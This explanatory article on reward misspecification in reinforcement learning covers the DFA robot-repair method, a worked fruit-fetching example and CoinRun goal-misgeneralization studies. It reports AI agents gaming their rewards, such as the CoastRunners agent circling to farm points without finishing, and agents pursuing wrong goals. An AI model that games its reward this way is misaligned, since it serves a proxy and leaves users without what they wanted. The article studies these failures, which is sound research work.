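# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning

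## What it means for a reward to be misspecified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model) learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward, which a designer chooses. The reward is misspecified when it doesn't match what the user wants. Training then makes the agent better at earning the reward, but the user gets something other than what they wanted.

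The standard formal picture is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a household robot might be the position of its arm and whatever lies on the kitchen counter. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (perhaps with some randomness), and the reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes. One run of the task yields a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

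G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away is worth about 60% of the same reward now. The environment or the policy can be random, so researchers compare policies by expected return, the average return over many runs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues write the expected return of a policy π as J(π) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Training searches for a policy with a high J.

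Training optimises the agent's behaviour for the training reward, R, without reference to the user. R may be a few lines of code or a neural network (a reward model) that learned to score behaviour, often from people's judgements about which of two runs is better. The desired reward, R′, would express what the user wants. It is seldom written down, and if it were, the designer would presumably have used it. Many papers call R the proxy reward and R′ the true reward.

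With both in hand the definition is short. R is misspecified when the best policy for R earns less R′ than the best policy for R′ does:

J_R′(best policy for R) < J_R′(best policy for R′)

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's regret as how far its expected return falls short of an optimal policy's.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case involving an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players by 20 percent on average without finishing the race.

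Researchers call behaviour like that reward hacking, meaning that a policy scores well on R by doing something that scores badly on R′. Misspecification is a relation between two rewards in a given environment, not a kind of behaviour. It can leave the user much worse off even when the policy does nothing that looks like cheating.

### Apples, or any fruit

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for repairing robot policies with the user's help, and gives an example of this plainer kind. The task is "get the fruit". The policy learned from the reward "get the apples", but the user would prefer "get any fruit". The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the ones that follow are invented to make the loss countable.

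Suppose every training scene is a counter with one apple on it and no other fruit. The reward for a run is 1 if the robot brings a fruit that counts and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A run that delivers the apple gets 1 whether the reward counts only apples or any fruit, and a run in which the robot drops the apple gets 0 either way. The two rewards agree on every run in the training log, so ten million such scenes are no better than ten for telling them apart. More data helps only if some scenes contain another fruit, such as a pear.

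Abdel Sadek and colleagues call scenes like these non-distinguishing levels, where a level is one configuration of the environment. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there can never provide evidence against the proxy. A pears-only counter is a distinguishing level, because the best behaviour under one reward can score poorly under the other.

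Now the robot goes to work in a home where 60% of scenes hold an apple and 40% hold only pears. It fetches the apples and leaves the pears:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

A score of 0.6 is the highest possible under the robot's own reward, since the other 40% of scenes have no apple to fetch. The robot could have earned 1.0 under the user's reward, so the regret is 0.4. A designer who monitored the robot in the home and scored it with R would see nothing wrong.

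In a pears-only scene, the "apples" reward is zero whatever the robot does, so every action ties for best, including fetching the pear. A policy that happened to bring pears would be optimal for both rewards. The figure of 0.6 assumes that the robot leaves the pears, which a tiny penalty for moving would ensure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues handle ties by comparing whole sets of optimal policies. They call a level "possibly" distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal. The definition of misspecification should be read the same way, so that R is misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies falls short on the true goal.

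The example also shows that whether R is misspecified depends on where the policy will run. In a home where every scene looked like the training scenes, "apples" would serve this user with zero regret.

In the reverse example, the robot learns from "any fruit" while the user wants only apples, and the home is the same 60/40 one. The robot brings fruit every time and earns 1.0 out of a possible 1.0 by its own reward. By the user's reward it earns 0.6, which is the most it could have earned, so the regret is zero. As long as bringing an unwanted pear carries no penalty, "any fruit" is not misspecified for this home.

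The reward would be misspecified if the user disliked getting pears, with each one counting as, say, −0.5. It would also be misspecified if pears displaced apples. For example, if the robot fetches one fruit per run and half of the apple scenes also contain a pear that is easier to reach, it will bring back the pear instead of the apple in those scenes.

| Training reward | The user wants | Scenes in the home | Earned by training reward | Earned by user's reward | Regret |
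|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Any fruit | 60% apple, 40% only pears | 0.6 of 0.6 | 0.6 of 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Any fruit | Apples; pears harmless | Same | 1.0 of 1.0 | 0.6 of 0.6 | 0 |
| Any fruit | Apples; each pear costs 0.5 | Same | 1.0 of 1.0 | 0.4 of 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Any fruit | Apples; pears harmless | Same, but a pear lies nearer in half of the apple scenes | 1.0 of 1.0 | 0.3 of 0.6 | 0.3 |

A training reward that is too narrow falls short because the agent leaves wanted things undone. One that is too broad falls short only when the extra things it rewards have a downside or get in the way. The fourth column is perfect in every row.

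An agent can fall short of the best possible performance, and so have regret, without doing harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this point and proposes comparing performance with a baseline, the value the user would get if nobody deployed the agent. With no robot, nobody fetches any fruit, so the baseline is 0. The apples-only robot has a regret of 0.4 but still leaves its user better off than having no robot. The fruit-fetching robot can do worse than the baseline. If each unwanted pear reduces the value by 2, the total is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the user should switch the robot off. The robot breaks even if each unwanted pear reduces the value by 1.5. Performance below the baseline can be detrimental without being catastrophic, and Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase.

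### What the policy and the user can see

Peng and colleagues describe the shift from R to R′ as "unknown to both the model and end user", where "unknown" covers two different things.

Each update to the policy network depends on observations, actions and values of the training reward R, but not on the intended reward R′. If this user had the opposite taste in fruit and the training scenes were the same, every update would be identical. A language model might be able to describe the difference between the two rewards, but it would still receive no training signal about R′. After deployment the policy is often not updated at all, so mistakes in the kitchen don't change it either.

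The user, by contrast, does have R′, at least in the sense of recognising a disappointing result. But until a pears-only scene arises, they see a robot that brings apples when there are apples, which is what a correctly trained robot would do. How long this lasts depends on how rare pears-only scenes are. In the 60/40 home, if scenes are independent, the chance of five apple scenes in a row is about 8%, and of ten in a row about 0.6%, so the user will find out within days. If only one scene in a hundred were pears-only, a user would have a 37% chance of getting through a hundred runs without a disappointment.

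Users can also notice a failure without knowing its cause. A robot standing idle before a bowl of pears could have a camera fault, a jammed gripper or bad lighting. Peng and colleagues point out that people are not good at identifying which feature of a scene made an opaque model fail, and they give this as their reason for building a method to help. The reversed case may well be easier to diagnose, since an unwanted pear on the table is a fairly strong clue.

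### Three failures that look like misspecification

A robot can leave pears on the counter for reasons other than a misspecified reward. Each cause needs a different fix, so a wrong diagnosis wastes a lot of work.

**Unfamiliar observations.** Peng and colleagues open with a robot that crashes when its owner asks for a mug, because it saw only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory and the owner's mug is glass. The owner wants what the factory trained the robot to do, but the network has met an input outside its experience. They call this a state shift, as opposed to a reward shift. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the resulting failure capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently in new situations. Scoring the behaviour with R distinguishes this failure from misspecification. A robot that misses an apple because of its odd colour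 fails by its own reward, whereas the apples-only robot does not fail by its own reward when it is faced with pears.

The test can't show whether the owner thinks of the glass mug as a mug or a cup. If they think of it as a cup, the material matters to what they want, and a robot asked for a mug would be right to leave it on the shelf. The camera image is the same either way, so only the owner can say which is true.

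In **goal misgeneralization**, the policy is competent and the training reward was right, but training never separated the intended goal from some other goal, and the policy pursues the other one. Researchers have produced this effect in game-playing agents. In the fruit example, the designer rewards fetching any fruit, but every training scene contains only an apple, and the network learns to fetch only apples. The training log and the behaviour in front of the pears are the same as in the misspecified case. The two cases differ in the reward that the function would have given for a pear, which never came up in training.

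The difference between a misspecified reward and goal misgeneralization matters when someone tries to correct the policy. Suppose an agent is meant to fetch any fruit but has learned to fetch only apples, in training scenes that contained no pears. If the written reward is for any fruit, adding pears to the scenes means that fetching one earns reward, so further training can correct the policy. If the written reward is for apples, fetching a pear earns nothing and further training leaves the policy unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to remedy goal misgeneralization by finding situations that distinguish the true goal from the learned one and training on them. They state that they assume a reliable reward signal in favour of the true goal in those situations, which a misspecified reward does not provide.

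One could instead classify failures by the rewards the policy actually received in training. The original fruit example would then be a case of goal misgeneralization, since the user would have endorsed every one of those rewards. That is defensible, and some of the disagreement about how to classify particular failures comes from this choice. But the label would no longer indicate whether adding pears to the training scenes will help, as it does when we classify by the reward as written. The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows for. A designer might write "apples" when the user wants any fruit, and the network might then learn to pursue "round red things".

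**Too little training.** *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) has the clearest example of too little training, from a browser tool for teaching undergraduates. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and gets a reward of +10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. Each step has a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.95. Falling into either of two pits ends the run, normally with a reward of −10. Students can edit the rewards, and a natural first experiment is to change the reward for falling into a pit to +5. In Jueng's tests of this change, the agent learned to fall into a pit in all ten runs, each with a different random seed.

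It looks like a textbook misspecified reward. But the goal is eight steps away and the nearest pit four, and the discounted returns are easy to work out:

Goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

Pit at +5: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00

With the pit's reward at +5, walking to the goal still earns a higher return under the reward that the student wrote. The agent ended up in the pit because the pit is close and ends the run, so the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. Jueng calls this an exploration failure. The pit becomes the best destination only when its reward passes 7.774, the value at which the two returns are equal. At +20, the reward itself is the cause: walking into the pit has a return of 16.86, so the best policy for the written reward goes there, and the agent again learned to do so in ten runs out of ten. The two cases look the same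 on screen, and Jueng admits to having first misread the +5 case as reward hacking.

More training or exploration should correct the agent's behaviour at +5, but at +20 it only makes the agent reach the pit more reliably. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. It attributes such behaviour to the specification, not to a flaw in the algorithm.

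The +5 reward for pits plainly contributed to the agent's failure. In Jueng's other experiments, with the pits at their usual −10, an agent with the same exploration setting learned the best route within 600 rounds of practice. The +5 reward is also misspecified under a stricter definition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. A designer who wants the agent kept out of pits would rather see it wander harmlessly than fall in. The +5 reward reverses that preference, even though it still ranks the goal first.

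Skalse and colleagues also consider the whole ranking, calling a pair of rewards hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. They have a good reason to look beyond the optimal policy, since real training often stops short of it and a guarantee about the optimum then doesn't apply. But their definition includes too many pairs. They prove that if one considers all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal.

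Their cleaning robot is a small example. The true value of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is 1, 1.5 and 3, and the training reward is 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore gets more training reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but has less true value (2.5 against 3), so the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet a robot that is free to clean all three rooms will do so under either reward, and the owner loses nothing, so the definition by best policies counts the training reward as correctly specified. That definition is more useful for judging whether a finished, well-trained policy serves its user, but it can also accept a reward like +5 that leads a half-trained agent astray.

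Jueng could distinguish the two pit cases because a grid of 25 cells is small enough to compute the best policy exactly and compare. Nobody can compute the best policy exactly for a robot in a kitchen, and nobody has a record of the user's R′ to score the robot with. The only option left is to test the robot on some pears and ask the user what they think of the result.

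## A household robot asked to get the fruit

Peng and colleagues built a repair procedure around that kind of question and named it Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), after its three phases. When a robot fails in front of its owner, the owner demonstrates the correct behavior once, and the system works out what to ask so that this one demonstration can replace many.

In the paper, the fruit is only an illustration of a reward shift, and the glass mug illustrates a state shift (an unfamiliar scene).

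### When a difference matters

The usual defence against state shifts is data augmentation. Engineers copy their training examples and change something in the images, such as the colour of a mug, but keep the recorded actions. A network trained on the copies learns to act the same way whatever the colour. The actions for picking up a ceramic mug can also teach the robot to pick up a glass one of about the same size and shape.

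This helps only if the changed property doesn't affect what the robot should do. Peng and colleagues call such a property, or "concept", task-irrelevant, and call a concept task-relevant if changing it should change the robot's behaviour.

The kind of fruit on the counter is irrelevant to a user who would eat any of it, but relevant to someone baking an apple pie. Both may say "get the fruit" and have the same fruit on the counter, so the robot can't tell them apart from the instruction or the camera image. The designer can't settle the question in advance either, because the answer differs between users. Augmenting the training data with every kind of fruit would suit the first user, but the robot might then bring the baker a pear. Finding out which concepts are irrelevant to a user therefore requires learning something about R′.

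### From one pear to every fruit

Peng and colleagues explain their method mainly with the mug. On the fruit task it would run as follows.

The robot finds a pear on the counter and stands still. The system has no access to R′ and can't score the run, so it asks the owner whether the robot succeeded. The owner says no and demonstrates fetching the pear.

The system then looks for a version of the scene in which the robot would have done what the owner just did. It needs two tools for this. One turns an image into a list of the objects present and their properties (the paper writes this mapping as Φ), and the other is an editor that changes entries in the list and produces the matching image. With these the system searches for the smallest edit, Δφ, that brings the robot's actions into line with the owner's:

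minimise over Δφ: Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s′₀)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ)ᵢⱼ]

subject to: |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t

Here s′₀ is the scene in which the robot failed and s₀ᶜᶠ is the edited scene ("cf" for counterfactual). The term 1[…] equals 1 if concept j of object i differs between the two scenes and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changes. The owner's action at step t is aₜʰ, the policy's action in the edited scene is aₜᶜᶠ, and ε is the largest difference between them that still counts as a match.

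Suppose the scene holds a green pear and a blue bowl. If the system recolours the bowl or paints the pear red, the robot still stands idle. If the system turns the pear into an apple, the robot fetches the apple, much as the owner fetched the pear. This edit works with a single change, so the search returns it. Peng and colleagues call the robot's run in the edited scene a counterfactual demonstration.

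The search treats the policy as a black box. It only runs the policy and observes what it does, so the edit it returns reflects what the policy responds to, which may not be what the designer wrote down. If the policy had learned to fetch round red things, a green apple would leave the robot idle too, and the smallest edit would have to change both shape and colour. If the robot stood idle because of a jammed gripper, no edit to the scene would make it move and the search would return nothing, which is also useful to know.

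The owner then sees the failed run beside the counterfactual one and says whether the difference should matter. This owner will accept any fruit, so says no. The system copies the owner's demonstration, replacing the pear in the images with an apple, an orange and every other fruit on its list, and leaves the actions unchanged. With ten kinds of fruit on the list, one demonstration becomes ten. The system then fine-tunes the policy on this set by supervised learning, adjusting the network until it reproduces the recorded actions when it receives those images. If the owner still reports a failure, the cycle starts again.

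This saves the owner time. In *A faster way to teach a robot*, an MIT news article about the work, Peng says, "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs." But the copied actions have to fit the new object. A grip recorded on a pear will probably work for an apple, but probably not for a bunch of grapes.

### Owners who care which fruit they get

If the owner wants only apples and the factory trained the robot on apples, the robot correctly leaves the pear. The owner has no complaint, so the cycle never starts.

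The argument for asking the owner a question seems strongest when the owner wants only pears, perhaps because of an apple allergy. The apples-only robot ignores the pear, and this owner demonstrates fetching it, exactly as the any-fruit owner did. The search finds the same edit and the system asks the same question, but this owner answers that the kind of fruit matters, so the system makes no copies and fine-tunes on the one demonstration. The two owners have different desired rewards but gave identical demonstrations, so the system could not have told them apart without the question.

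Some wrong answers are worse than others. An owner who says "it matters" by mistake has to give more demonstrations. If the pears-only owner says "it doesn't matter" by mistake, the system produces a demonstration for every fruit on its list and teaches the robot to bring apples to someone who is allergic to them.

DFA is less well suited to a training reward that is too broad. Suppose a robot trained on "any fruit" brings a pear to someone who wants only apples. The owner demonstrates the correct behavior by leaving the pear alone. The smallest edit to the scene that makes the robot stay still might turn the pear into a mug, and the owner must then say whether that difference matters. The difference is irrelevant by the paper's definition, because the owner wants the robot to stay still in both scenes. But if the owner says so, the system will copy the "stay still" demonstration to every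 object on its list, including apples, so the robot will learn to leave them alone too.

The owner needs to say that pears and oranges should be treated like mugs, but apples shouldn't. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their users can declare only one value of a concept irrelevant or all of them, while real users might want to group blue with green and keep red separate.

### What the experiments tested

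Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated domains, none of which included the fruit task. In 2D Navigation, an agent has 20 steps to reach a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it has 35 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. In VIMA, a robot arm has to put one object on another on a tabletop. Colour is the only concept in the first two domains, and most objects there can be one of four colours. VIMA has 29 shapes and 81 colours.

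They first ran a pilot to check whether people need help at all. Five people each watched failures in five VIMA tasks, without counterfactuals, and tried to pick out the concepts relevant to the task. None did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they weren't sure what would affect the robot, and the other three listed too few. Given the task "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", those three chose the colour of the target but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could have been anything other than a pan. The same thing could easily happen with fruit, since someone who has only seen apples on the counter has little reason to mention pears. Five people is a very small sample, but the explanations for their mistakes are plausible.

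In the main study, 20 participants completed 12 tasks each in person at MIT. They watched the robot fail, named the object and property they thought had caused the failure, and judged whether that property should matter for the goal they had been given. The correct answer was "none" for failures whose cause was not on the list of concepts, such as a goal in a different corner. Participants who saw counterfactual demonstrations identified the cause more accurately than those who saw only the failure (p < .001 in all three domains). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has the most properties to choose from.

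This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the counterfactual nearly gives away the answer. The search has already found the cause of the failure and changed it, so the participant only has to spot the difference between two scenes. The experiment shows that people understand the display, which is necessary, but only the user can judge whether the difference matters.

When the property mattered to the assigned goal, as colour does in "go to the blue object", participants correctly rejected the edited scene 79% of the time. They answered differently when the goal made the same kind of property irrelevant (again p < .001), so they were not simply approving or rejecting every scene.

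But the researchers assigned the desired rewards. A participant who has just read "go to the blue object" and must say whether colour matters is answering a comprehension question, and 21% is a lot of mistakes for that. These are also the harmful kind of mistake, where a person dismisses a difference that matters. Real owners might do better because they know their own tastes, or worse because many will never have considered whether "fruit" includes pears.

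The fine-tuning experiment compared four ways of choosing what to augment: all concepts at random, people's answers without counterfactuals, people's answers with them, and perfect feedback. The researchers tested each fine-tuned policy on ten new tasks drawn from the desired reward. More accurate feedback led to more efficient fine-tuning. However, the researchers augmented the correct concept as often as each group had identified it in that domain, and a random one otherwise, rather than using any participant's own answers. They also tested only tasks where the changed property was irrelevant, so they did not measure how a policy behaves after its user has wrongly approved an edit, as happened in 21% of the cases above.

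### How much of this concerns reward?

The paper lists distance to the goal as the training reward for each domain, but the policies learned from demonstrations (ten in each of the two simpler domains) by imitation, not from that reward. No policy in the paper was trained on a misspecified reward and then repaired.

The failures also differ from the fruit robot's. An agent that has only seen red goals might fail to reach a blue one, even though the user would accept any colour. It would end up far from the goal, so on a natural reading it would also fail by the training reward, unlike the apples-only robot. Its failure would come from unfamiliar observations or a wrongly learned goal.

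*Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, a workshop-length paper on the same problem, distinguishes an agent that can't infer the desired goal from one that doesn't know how to act towards it, and suggests that the difference should affect fine-tuning. DFA's search doesn't separate the two, because a robot that fails to recognise pears and a robot trained to ignore them will both start working when the pear is replaced with an apple. This may not matter much for DFA, since demonstrations of fetching pears are a sensible remedy for both.

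DFA changes the policy but not the reward R. If anyone later resumed reinforcement learning under the apples reward, even a tiny penalty for moving would train the repaired robot to leave pears alone again.

An oracle, a program that already knew the correct behaviour, supplied the demonstrations that participants would have had to give at home. This kept the study manageable, but it avoided a problem that human demonstrations could cause. The search accepts an edit only if the robot's actions stay within ε of the demonstrated ones at every step. If an owner reaches around the bowl from the left and the robot would have gone from the right, the search might find no match, even though both routes get the fruit. Peng and colleagues note that the search could compare whole trajectories instead of single steps, which might help.

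The search was exhaustive. Each VIMA object can take 28 other shapes or 80 other colours, so four objects allow 432 single changes, few enough for a simulator to try them all. Searching every combination of shape and colour for all four objects would mean trying about 30 trillion. Peng and colleagues relied on privileged information about the objects, and on first checking whether an object's presence made any difference. They concede that brute force may not be practical elsewhere, and that real scenes can be cluttered with any number of objects that nobody listed in advance.

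### One answer per task, or two?

Peng and colleagues call their study "between-subject", which would mean some participants saw counterfactuals and others didn't. Their results section fits this, since it compares "users who received counterfactuals" with users who saw behaviour alone.

The paper's description of the procedure doesn't fit this. It says that for each task, participants first saw the failure and gave an answer, and "next" saw a counterfactual demonstration and repeated the process. Read literally, this means every participant answered every task twice.

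The number of responses doesn't quite settle whether the study used separate groups or had each participant answer twice. Twenty people answering 12 tasks once would give the reported 240 responses. Answering twice would give 480, unless the researchers counted each pair of answers as one response. The chi-squared test they used for accuracy assumes independent answers, so it suits separate groups but not paired answers. On balance the evidence favours separate groups, but the procedure as written contradicts that. The paper also reports that 24% of participants had a technical background, which would be 4.8 of the 20 people.

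If everyone answered twice, the counterfactual always came second, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try. If participants were split into equal groups, each group had only ten people. Either way, one person's 12 answers are not independent of each other, so the p-values are probably too small. The effect is likely real, given how much the counterfactual reveals, but the study is weak evidence about its size.

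### What later work has done about the assumptions

DFA needs a new demonstration after every failure. *Mulligan* (2026), which describes a method for collecting robot training data, suggests how much time this takes. It uses "counterfactual demonstration" in a different sense, to mean a complete human demonstration that starts from the same point as the policy's failed attempt. The owner must give DFA this kind of demonstration before its search begins. Each one takes as much of the operator's time as any other full demonstration, so in *Mulligan* the operator chooses when to record one instead of doing so after every failure.

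D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, use no new demonstrations. They alter the lighting, table or clutter in scenes from existing recordings and measure how much the policy's predicted action changes, which they call action drift. Ranking 22 altered conditions by drift gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the policy's actual failure rate (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.88 on two simulated tasks). They then fine-tuned the policy on a few altered snippets, chosen to cover different kinds of drift. On a task where two arms hand over a cube, average success in the altered conditions rose from 30% to 96% with 20 selected snippets, compared with 56% with 20 random ones. On cube stacking, it rose from 32% to 76% with 30 selected snippets, compared with 60% with random ones. These results are averages over three training runs in simulation, and D'urso and colleagues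 do not claim statistical significance.

High drift is a fault only if the robot should have acted the same way in both scenes. A robot that reaches for an apple but leaves a pear would show high drift, which is a defect for the user who wants any fruit but correct behaviour for the pie baker. D'urso and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting in advance, by hand, only alterations that leave the task unchanged, whereas in DFA the user decides whether an alteration matters.

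Relying on an image editor was bold in 2023 and is much less so now. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses generative image editing to find which changes to a scene will degrade a robot policy, though a team of testers first selects the factors to vary. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) edits whole recordings. A video generator redraws a demonstration with changes such as a differently coloured object, and the recorded actions stay the same, much as in DFA's last phase.

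They tested this on two physical robots. One learned from 43 recordings of picking up a red cube, plus redrawn copies with a blue cube and a matching instruction. When both cubes were on the table and the instruction was to take the blue one, it succeeded in 9 of 21 trials, while a policy trained only on the original recordings never succeeded. On the original red-cube task, it succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and the other policy in 14 of 20, a difference that could be chance. The second robot learned from 100 recordings with black objects, each redrawn in seven other versions. In 40 trials with objects in new colours, the redrawn versions raised its success rate from zero to 47.5%.

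These are the real-robot results that DFA lacked, at least for copying demonstrations. The researchers knew that colour mattered in the cube task and was irrelevant for the other robot. When they produced varied edits for their simulated tests, a vision-language model chose what to change, without input from users. The generator also keeps the outlines of the original recording so that the actions still fit, which means it could turn a green pear yellow but couldn't turn it into a banana.

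This approach still needs a source for the list of concepts and a way to decide which ones matter. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to make that decision. GPT-4 receives the instruction and a list of possible objects and colours, and labels each one as relevant or irrelevant. The system then hides everything irrelevant from the policy. In the paper's opening example, a Spot robot brings someone an orange in response to "bring me a fruit". The language model can already identify oranges as fruit, so nobody has to demonstrate or explain it.

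In the simulated experiments, the language model's selections worked about as well as those that people made, and took a fraction of the time. But the simulator still supplied the list of features and the outlines of the objects, an oracle gave the demonstrations, and three of the researchers decided the correct answers. The model's selections can also only reflect what people usually mean. "Get the fruit" presumably means any fruit, an interpretation that would have prevented the original user's problem with the apples-only robot but would be wrong for the pie baker. A variant of the method lets a person inspect the model's selection and correct it.

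*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) addresses the pie baker's problem more directly. It treats relevance as dependent on a preference θ that the user hasn't stated, as well as on the scene s and the instruction ℓ. The probability that ŝ is the right simplified view of the scene is then a weighted average over possible preferences:

P(ŝ | s, ℓ) = Σ_θ P(ŝ | s, ℓ, θ) P(θ | s, ℓ)

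If 70% of people who say "get the fruit" would take any fruit and the rest want only apples, a system with no other information about its user should assign a 70% probability to the user accepting any fruit. If the user then does something the instruction can't explain, such as walking past the pears to take an apple, the system looks for a hidden preference that would explain it. In a kitchen that has only ever held apples, a user who wants only apples would behave the same way as one who would take any fruit, so the system would have nothing to explain.

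## Game agents whose training levels do not separate two goals

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers built to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. In the original design, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles in between, some of them moving, kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns a reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps. Because the coin is always at the far right, these levels do not separate the goal of collecting the coin from the goal of reaching the far right.

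A program generates the levels, so the agent's designers can train it on as many different ones as they like. But the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" call for the same behaviour in all of them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents could still handle the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers present this as the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal even though the training reward was correct.

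Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. The failures include levels where it died or got stuck. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves collected the coin in 55.50%, so evidently an agent can collect it more than half the time just by moving right.

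The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be luck over 50,000 levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may simply have been better at staying alive. They also show the agent jumping against the end wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. This behavior is more informative than the 59% score, which could equally well come from an agent that pursues the coin but is bad at getting it.

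Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline: how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed a coin they could see less often than this, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. This suggests that seeing the coin had some effect, so the usual summary that the agent ignores the coin is probably a bit too strong.

Agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the test when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place, and a larger share of such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. The training levels therefore didn't need to look like the test levels, as long as getting the reward depended to some extent on where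 the coin was.

Agents in a maze game needed more variety in training than agents in CoinRun, so the 2% of varied levels that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and made the region larger for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on the location until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

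In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the detours reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

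### The actor and the critic learned different goals

The agents in these experiments had an actor and a critic built on a shared neural network. The actor is the policy, and it alone chooses actions. The critic estimates the return still to come from the current state, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, to find out what it had learned. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

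They then replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had learned the same goal, the character should have stopped there. Instead, it passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor something like "move right", both of which led to the coin in the training levels.

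Anyone who inspected the critic to find the agent's goal would have got the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" predicts that agents will pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they depend on simpler features or offer more frequent success. This fits the paper's results, since an agent can move right without recognising a coin, and it must collect a key before it can open any chest. The paper leaves the question of which wrong goals agents are most likely to learn to later work.

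They also propose a formal way to tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, by comparing two explanations of its path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following a simple table of reactions to what is in front of it. In a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

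### How this differs from the fruit robot

The CoinRun reward matched what the designers wanted, because it gave the agent 10 for reaching the coin wherever the coin was. But in the training levels, the coin was always in the same place. The fruit robot's written reward, by contrast, was itself too narrow.

Once the coin has moved, the CoinRun agent's own training reward reveals the failure, because the agent gets zero whenever it misses the coin. The same check would not have revealed a problem with the apples-only robot.

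However, neither failure shows up in the return during training. In a CoinRun training level, an agent pursuing the coin would take the same route as one pursuing the end wall, finish at the same step and receive the same 10 points.

One of the maze experiments falls between these cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. They call this goal misgeneralization if the designer meant lines. But the designer could just as well have meant yellow things. "Reach the yellow line" fits both goals, so someone has to specify which one the agent should pursue.

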